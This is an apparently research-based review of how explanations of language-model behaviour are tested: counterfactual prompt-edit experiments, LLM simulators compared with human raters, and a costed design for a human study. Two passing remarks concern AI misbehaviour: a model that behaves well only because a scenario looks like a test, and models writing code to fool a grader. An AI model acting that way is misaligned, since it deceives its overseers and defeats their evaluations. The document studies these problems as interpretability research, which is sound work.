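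The tools did change some predictions. The natural language autoencoder mostly made Opus more likely to predict no effect, so Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. The passages usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but a judge model found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

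Some passages were misleading. In one conversation, nobody had asked about the Twitch channel "xqc", but Gemma looked it up because the name was a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The passages described Gemma as listing famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

Some researchers argue that these tools are better for suggesting explanations than for testing them. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of odd behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

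The test has a strong control but no high anchor, so nobody knows how well Opus could have predicted with a perfect explanation. There seems to be at least a little room for improvement. After training on thousands of CHIVE experiments, Qwen3-8B predicted the effects of edits on its own behaviour about as well as Opus did, and slightly better on the unfiltered claims. A placebo of irrelevant passages of the same length could also have shown whether Gemini did worse because of the content of the autoencoder's passages or their length.

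In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic often uses such tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. Most of the case studies in the cards lack a comparison with reading the transcript, so it is unclear how much the tools added. The researchers recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as no more than suggestive.

In a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of them adds that this was not where the tools seemed most promising. They may be more useful when nobody can design a clean experiment. For example, a model might behave well only because a dangerous scenario looks like a test, and researchers may be unable to write one realistic enough to rule this out.

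### What a null result with AI readers implies for people

Part of CHIVE's result probably applies to people too. If a tool's output almost never states what caused the behaviour, a person can't read the cause there either, and would have to search thousands of words to discover that it's missing.

But a person might predict less well than Opus without explanations, and so have more to gain from them. Mills and colleagues had ten people make some of the same predictions as GPT-4, and GPT-4 did better on almost every topic and kind of explanation. On questions about hiring, the models' written reasons and highlighted words helped the people but not GPT-4. The researchers conclude that a finding of no benefit on their benchmark is more likely to be wrong about people than a finding of benefit.

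Other results also suggest that weaker readers gain more. Hong and Roth gave explanations from GPT-4 and two other models to a weaker and a stronger LLM simulator. Accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for the weaker simulator and 15 for the stronger. But their human volunteers, tested on a subset of the questions, gained only two points, so people don't simply behave like a weak model. The simulators could apparently decline to guess, so some of their gain may have come from answering more often once they had an explanation.

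The choice of simulator can even reverse a result. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five simulators. The explanations helped the weakest simulators but misled the strongest with confident details that were often wrong. If an explanation doesn't help AI simulators, that is a reason to expect less from it, but it may still help people.

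### When simulators bypass the explanation

A simulator may also score well without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tested this with text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's occupation from a short biography. The classifier was wrong on half of the test items, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 50%.

The researchers detected the problem with a condition in which the simulator was given only the task and the class names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behavior. It still scored above 70% on several datasets, which required matching at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding examples and explanations left most predictions unchanged. On film reviews, simulators gave the true answer almost every time, whatever else they were given.

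The content of the explanations often made little difference. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another with "Dentistry" and "teeth". The simulator scored 71.2% with either. Explanations helped most with emotions that the simulator could not easily tell apart without them, such as anger and annoyance.

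This pattern appeared with concepts, highlighted words and written reasons, and with three of the four simulators. The researchers do not claim this proves that the simulators ignored the explanations, since the explanations may have contained little useful information. They also tested only fairly small models, without step-by-step reasoning, and larger ones may behave differently.

An earlier remedy was to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that a simulator has to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations. But an explanation can then score well just by revealing what the labels mean. The researchers showed this with a baseline that only names the predicted class, which outscored every real method despite explaining nothing about how the classifier works.

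They recommend always including such a baseline, using more items that the classifier gets wrong, reporting results separately for each of several simulators, and choosing tasks that a language model can't solve from what it already knows.

### Which explanations help a simulator most?

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compared explanations that point to parts of a text with reasons that models wrote themselves. Three models answered 1,204 questions about short passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage. Averaging the three models' results gives:

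| Explanation | Uplift in exactly matching answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 21.5 |
| The most influential sentence | 13.8 |
| The most influential sentence and words | 8.6 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3.5 |
| The influential text, rewritten fluently by a language model | 2.1 |
| The most influential words | −0.3 |

Single words were useless, perhaps because they gave too little context. Evidence rewritten in fluent prose wasn't very helpful either, although people might well have rated it higher. The 21.5 points for step-by-step reasoning overstate what the simulator learned about the particular model, because the same reasoning also helped it predict other models.

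The researchers also trained small models to imitate each of the three, with and without its explanations. Step-by-step reasoning helped again, but the gains from pointing to parts of the text did not reliably carry over. Two automated tests can therefore give different results for the same explanations.

### Scoring internal features

Researchers with millions of feature labels to check have little choice but to automate, and they commonly use three scores. In simulation scoring, a language model reads the label and predicts how strongly the feature responds to each word in a text. In detection, it predicts only whether a passage activates the feature, and in fuzzing, whether a highlighted word does. A low score may mean that the label is poor or that the feature has no clear meaning.

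Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, therefore left out the label. The task was to find the one passage out of five that did not activate the feature. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. People averaged 65% across 56 features, and 78% on passages that activated a feature most strongly.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The human raters were the authors, who knew far more about such features than most people. Their method shows whether a feature has a recognisable pattern, but its label could still be wrong or uninformative, so labels need to be tested separately.

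### How closely do models and people agree?

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave 14 language models adapted versions of the tasks from five published human studies and checked whether the models' results followed the same order as the human results. One of the studies, for example, had taught people to estimate blood alcohol levels, and another had asked people how likely they were to watch a recommended film.

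| Study | Basis of comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Scores for 56 features | Rank correlation of 0.85 |
| Kenny and colleagues | Order of results in five studies | Average rank correlation of 0.65 |
| Hong and Roth | Single yes/no predictions | Same prediction about 60% of the time |
| Mills and colleagues | Overall effect of four kinds of explanation | No clear benefit for people or GPT-4 |

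Agreement is best when the model and the people do the same simple task, and worst for single predictions, where two people guessing at random would agree half the time. Kenny and colleagues' average is also weaker evidence than it looks, because three of their five studies had only three conditions to rank, and a random ranking of three would correlate positively with people's ranking half the time. The average correlations for individual models ranged from 0.31 to 0.88.

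Their margins of error also leave out the uncertainty in the human order. In the blood alcohol study, the three groups had close scores of 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%, so the true order may be different.

Kenny and colleagues explain when a simulator should rank conditions correctly even if its scores are wrong. For example, if people score 60% without an explanation and 68% with one, while a simulator scores 82% and 88%, the simulator is 22 points too high in the first condition and 20 in the second. It still ranks them correctly because its errors differ by only 2 points, less than the human gap of 8. If the human gap were 1 point, the same 2-point difference could reverse the order. Simulators are therefore most reliable for large effects, which are also the easiest to confirm with people.

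### When is a simulator enough?

A simulator is a reasonable first filter for many versions of an explanation, provided the test includes a control without explanations, a baseline that reveals only the answer, and an explanation of known value. Researchers can then test the best versions on people. Including a few rejected versions is also sensible, because a simulator that already predicts well may not improve when given an explanation that would help a person.

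*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* goes further and uses a model's simulation score to approximate how useful explanations are to people, citing earlier evidence that the two are positively correlated. The score is reasonable for roughly ranking explanations, but the agreement reported so far is too uneven to support claims about how much they help people.

Testing whether an explanation informs people requires human participants, especially if the expected uplift is small. So does testing anything that depends on human perception or attention, such as whether users notice the right part of a heatmap, lose interest halfway through a long explanation, or become overconfident. Kenny and colleagues, for instance, gave their models feature importance as text and numbers, so their results don't show how well people would read the same information from a heatmap.

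People may also be easier to persuade than language models. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), explanations that scored well for quality were not correspondingly useful to language models. The paper suggests that this gap could be larger for people, who tend to be more easily swayed by fluent writing.

The intended reader of an explanation may itself be an AI agent. Researchers already judge interpretability tools by how much they help agents that audit other models. Agents are the real users of such tools, so CHIVE's null result applies directly, at least to behaviour that depends on something in the prompt. Researchers should test the tools with the agent that will use them, since the same tools left Opus's predictions about as accurate as before but made Gemini's much worse. If a person uses the agent's report to decide what to do, that report is also an explanation, and researchers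 should test it on the people who will read it.

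## What would a complete study look like, and what would it cost?

Suppose a team has two ways of explaining a language model's answers and wants to know whether either helps people predict how an answer changes when someone edits the prompt. A study with five groups of 125 people would cost about £2,800 in participant payments and platform fees. Staff time would cost several times more.

### A model with a known rule

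The study needs a high anchor, so the team should use a model whose rule it knows. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes how to make one. The researchers invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of decision, such as choosing between two flats. The options always differ on the same five details. The researchers assigned each character a random weight from −100 to +100 for each detail, and the character picks the option with the higher weighted total. They then trained two language models on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. Both models learned the preferences well, as weights inferred from their new choices had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the assigned weights.

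Because the weights are random, the model is as likely to favor low ceilings as high ones, so participants can't rely on common sense. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes similar models in several sizes, so the method isn't limited to one model. The team should choose a model it can store on its own computers, so that no supplier can update it during the study.

Method A is the model's own written reason for its choice. The weights that Plunkett and colleagues' models reported had a correlation of about 0.5 with the weights they actually used, so such written reasons may well contain some information. Method B is a program that uses the model's internal activity to estimate which details most influenced the choice.

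### An example item

To make an item, a program draws two options at random, records the model's choice, changes one detail and records the choice again. The team generates many more items than it needs, then randomly selects 1,250 in which the choice changed and 1,250 in which it didn't. A participant who always predicts that the choice won't change will therefore score 50%.

In the example below, each detail has a score from 0 to 10. Only the high anchor group sees the weights.

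| Detail | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor space | 6 | 7 | +10 |
| Ceiling height | 3 | 8 | −80 |
| Quiet | 8 | 7 | +50 |
| Natural light | 3 | 9 | −10 |
| Nearness to shops | 4 | 6 | +20 |

Flat 1 has a total of 270 and Flat 2 has −190, so the model chooses Flat 1. The edit then lowers Flat 2's ceiling score from 8 to 1. This raises its total by 7 × 80 = 560 points to 370, so the model switches to Flat 2. Participants see both flats, the model's first choice and the edit, and predict the new choice.

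| Group | Explanation of the first choice |
|---|---|
| No explanation | (Nothing) |
| Placebo | "The AI compared the details of the two flats, and this comparison led it to choose Flat 1." |
| Method A | "I chose Flat 1 because it is the quieter of the two, and a quiet home matters a lot to me." |
| Method B | "Ceiling height had the most influence on the choice of Flat 1. The other details had much less." |
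| High anchor | "The AI multiplies each score by a weight and picks the higher total. The weights are: floor space +10, ceiling height −80, quiet +50, natural light −10, nearness to shops +20." |

Method A's reason is true, but quiet contributed little to this choice, and a reader would probably expect the model to stay with Flat 1. Method B's reason includes the right detail but not whether high or low ceilings make the model more likely to choose a flat. An attentive reader could work that out, since the model chose the flat with the lower ceiling.

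The model learns the planted weights only approximately. The high anchor should therefore give the weights inferred from the model's choices, and a program should apply them to all 2,500 items before the study starts. If the program predicts only 70% of the model's choices, the rule is too inaccurate to serve as a high anchor.

### Running the study

The team recruits through Prolific and preregisters the whole plan. Like Baer and colleagues, it accepts people in the UK or US who have a degree and an approval rate of at least 98% on earlier studies. Each person spends about 20 minutes on these steps:

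1. **Screening (3 minutes).** Participants apply a simple loan rule to five applications, answer a question about what they will be predicting, and write a few sentences that the team can check for signs of AI. Anyone who fails the question about the task can read the instructions again and retry once.
2. **Assignment.** The software puts those who pass into one of the five groups at random.
3. **Training (3 minutes).** Participants predict the model's choice in five practice items and see the correct answer after each. These items use kinds of decision that don't appear in the test.
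4. **Test (12 minutes).** Participants predict the model's choice in 20 items without feedback and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.
5. **Closing questions (2 minutes).** Participants describe how they made their predictions and guess what the study was meant to show.

Everyone trains for the same length of time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, similarly suggests training both the treatment and control groups when people's skill with AI tools could affect the result. The instructions should make clear that participants are predicting the AI's choice, not giving their own. To do this, Hong and Roth called the model a "robot" and asked for the robot's answer.

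The 2,500 items are divided into 125 sets of 20, and each set goes to one person in every group. All the explanations appear in the same typeface, and participants aren't told that other groups exist. The people who code the written answers don't see the group names, and the analyst prepares the analysis using shuffled group labels.

In the two main comparisons, the team tests A and B each against the placebo, with Hochberg's correction. It sets the smallest worthwhile gain at 7.5 percentage points, or three more correct predictions in 40, because it judges that a smaller gain wouldn't justify the time spent reading. If scores vary as much as they did in Baer and colleagues' two best groups, 125 people per group give about an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size.

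The team will interpret a poor result for A or B as a failure of the method only if the data show that the high anchor (the true rule) improves accuracy by more than 7.5 points over the placebo.

### The bill

Baer and colleagues paid participants £3 for an estimated 20 minutes, or £9 an hour. According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, that is the minimum recommended rate, and universities and non-profits also pay Prolific a fee equal to a third of what participants receive.

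| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 625 × £3 | £1,875 |
| Platform fee | One third of £1,875 | £625 |
| Pilot study | 50 × £3, plus fee | £200 |
| People who fail the screening | 100 × £0.45, plus fee | £60 |
| Total | | £2,760 |

A company would pay a fee of about 43%, bringing the total to £2,957, and either kind of customer may owe VAT on the fee. According to Prolific's *Finding the right participants*, researchers must pay people who are screened out at least 10p. The 45p in the table keeps their pay at £9 an hour for three minutes' work. The researcher also sets a limit on how many people can be screened out, and the study pauses when it reaches that limit.

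Staff time costs far more. If one researcher spends three months on the study and costs the employer £5,000 a month, that adds £15,000. Coding the written answers alone would take two people about 10 hours each, at a minute per answer.

A stricter standard of evidence would raise the cost only moderately. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for experiments on how AI affects people's performance, recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims. To detect the same smallest gain at that threshold with a two-tailed test, each group would need about 210 people, and the cost of participants and fees would rise from £2,500 to £4,200.

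### How to read the results

The following results are invented, but plausible given the studies described earlier.

| Group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Scored 80% or more | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 55% | 12 | 4 of 125 | 3.1 |
| Placebo | 56% | 12 | 5 of 125 | 3.3 |
| Method A | 58% | 14 | 10 of 125 | 4.3 |
| Method B | 66% | 19 | 36 of 125 | 3.8 |
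| High anchor | 81% | 17 | 80 of 125 | 4.4 |

The high anchor beat the placebo by 25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 21 to 29. The procedure therefore works, and people can use good information.

Method B beat the placebo by 10 points, with an interval from 6 to 14. It clearly informed people, although the true gain could be slightly below the 7.5 points that the team considers worthwhile. People who knew the rule gained 25 points, so B achieved less than half of the possible improvement. The written answers might show why. If many participants in B's group knew that ceilings mattered but thought the model favored high ones, the obvious next step is to add the direction of the effect to the explanation.

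Readers given method A scored 2 points higher than readers given the placebo, with an interval from −1 to 5. That excludes a gain of 7.5, so the team can conclude that A gives no worthwhile gain on these items. But A's readers were almost as confident as the people who knew the rule, so a team that had measured only confidence would have chosen the wrong method. Hong and Roth's volunteers showed a similar pattern.

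The guidelines include a template for reporting a result in one sentence. For method B, it might read, "When UK and US graduates predicted a fine-tuned model's choices after one detail changed, B's explanations raised their accuracy by 10 points (95% confidence interval 6 to 14) compared with a placebo, in a single 20-minute session; other models and kinds of behaviour need further evidence."

Now suppose that the high anchor group had scored only 58%, and A and B 57% each. The study could not then show whether either method works, because even people who had been told the exact rule did no better. The rule does predict the model, since a program checked it on every item, so the likely causes are that people couldn't do the arithmetic, misunderstood the edit or stopped trying. The team may be able to tell which from answer times and written answers. Many people also couldn't use Baer and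 colleagues' heatmaps, which were fully correct. The team should simplify the task, try it on a few people and repeat the study with new participants, rather than drop the low scorers and keep the first study's results.

Third, the high anchor may fail while method B scores 66%. B's gain over the placebo would still be valid, because the test was evidently sensitive enough to detect it. The high anchor probably failed because the rule was badly worded. The team would lose only its estimate of how much better an explanation could be.

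### What the report should contain

The MUSHRA standard ends with a list of what a test report must include. ITU wants readers to see the overall result first, preferably as a chart, and to find enough detail to repeat the test. Most of the list needs only small changes to suit a study of AI explanations.

| A MUSHRA report gives | A report on explanations should give |
|---|---|
| A chart of the results, with medians and the middle half of the grades | The same for each group's accuracy, with a dot for each person and an interval for each planned comparison |
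| How the experimenters selected listeners | Where participants came from, what they knew about AI and the subject, and how many failed the screening |
| The experimental design | The groups, the method of assignment, who was blind to what, and a link to the preregistration |
| How the experts chose the excerpts | How the items were drawn and from what pool, with all the items attached |
| The system that processed the sound | The model's exact version, settings and dates of use, and the settings of each explanation method |
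| The room and equipment | A picture of the screen as participants saw it, and the devices they used |
| The training and instructions | The full wording, and the practice items |
| The anchors, with code for any that are not standard | The full text of the placebo and high anchor, and how often the stated rule predicts the model |
| Post-screening methods | The number of people lost from each group and why, and the results with and without exclusions |
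| Statistical methods and significance levels | The same, plus the smallest gain worth having and any departure from the plan |
| The basis for each conclusion | The same, with the people, model and items to which it applies |

People who quit or run out of time belong in the row on exclusions. Prolific doesn't charge for them, so they are easy to overlook.

### Is this too slow, too expensive or too artificial?

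Some of the best evidence on these objections comes from human uplift studies, which measure how much access to an AI system improves people's performance at a task. In one study described by METR (2026), 153 novices attempted laboratory biology over eight weeks, with or without language models. The study cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it ran.

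A study of explanations can be much faster, because participants need only 20 minutes and a web browser. Still, the model could be out of date by the time the paper appears. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of human uplift studies, and one pointed out that if reviewers ask for a newer model, the study needs a whole new group of participants. This is a good reason to publish the items, software and training recipe. Another team could then plant the same preferences in a newer model and repeat the study to find out whether method B's gain carries over. The repeat would cost about £2,500 and take a few weeks' work.

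For biology, METR proposes that thorough trials be run about twice a year and that the results be used to judge how far to trust the quick automated tests developers run on every model. The same approach would suit explanations. METR says the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run such trials well, and that money matters less. This is consistent with the estimates above, in which staff time makes up most of the cost.

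Experts are harder to study. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees studied legal work with law students because lawyers' time was too expensive. When the explanations are meant for specialists, a small within-participants study of specialists is better than a large study of substitutes. If 20 radiologists each made 20 predictions with the explanation and 20 with a placebo, the study could detect a gain of roughly 12 or 13 points, assuming the benefit has a standard deviation of 15 points across radiologists. A study of this size could find a large benefit but could not rule out a modest one.

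The objection about realism is the strongest. Another interviewee, discussing simulated cyberattacks, asked, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Few people need to predict how a model will choose a flat from five scores. A method that fails on this task when the high anchor succeeds is a poor candidate for harder problems. Since a method that succeeds may still fail on ordinary behaviour, the team should then test it on items from real conversations. Karvonen and colleagues have investigated thousands of behaviours and measured how several prompt edits affected each one, so the team could draw its items from their data. The high anchor group would have to keep working on the flats, because nobody knows the complete cause of those behaviours.

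Even those items are simpler than the behaviour auditors care about most. Karvonen and colleagues note that their items are mostly coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, while Anthropic's system cards examine behaviour such as writing code to fool a grader. The researchers also point out that anyone who can run the model can find out what an edit does without an explanation. Explanations matter most when nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can't easily score predictions in those cases either.

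### Smaller tests for earlier stages

A researcher shouldn't recruit 625 people to test a week-old idea. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tried out a protocol on volunteers and concluded that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour and not pursue statistical power at all. Description is the right aim at first, because watching a few people misread a heatmap teaches a designer more than an average would. But description can't show that method B informs people better than a placebo, so a team that wants to publish that claim needs the larger study.

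| Stage | Suitable test | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| A new idea | 5 to 10 people talk through randomly drawn items | A list of what confuses people |
| Many versions to compare | An LLM simulator, with a control, an answer-only baseline and a high anchor | A rough ranking |
| One promising version | Placebo, method and high anchor, with 40 people each (£480 with fees) | A large gain, of about 12 points or more |
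| A claim that the method informs people | The full study | An estimate of the gain for these people and items |
| A claim that it helps at work | The intended users, making real decisions | Better or worse decisions in that job |

The second stage can use an existing score from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which measures how much an explanation helps a predictor anticipate a model's answers to slightly changed inputs. Because the score is based on the information in an explanation rather than the number of failures the explanation exposes, it should remain useful as models make fewer obvious mistakes.

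The third stage is probably the best value for most research groups. It has too few participants to show whether a small gain is real, but it includes the two comparisons that published studies most often lack. If the high anchor fails at this stage, the loss is £480 instead of £2,760.
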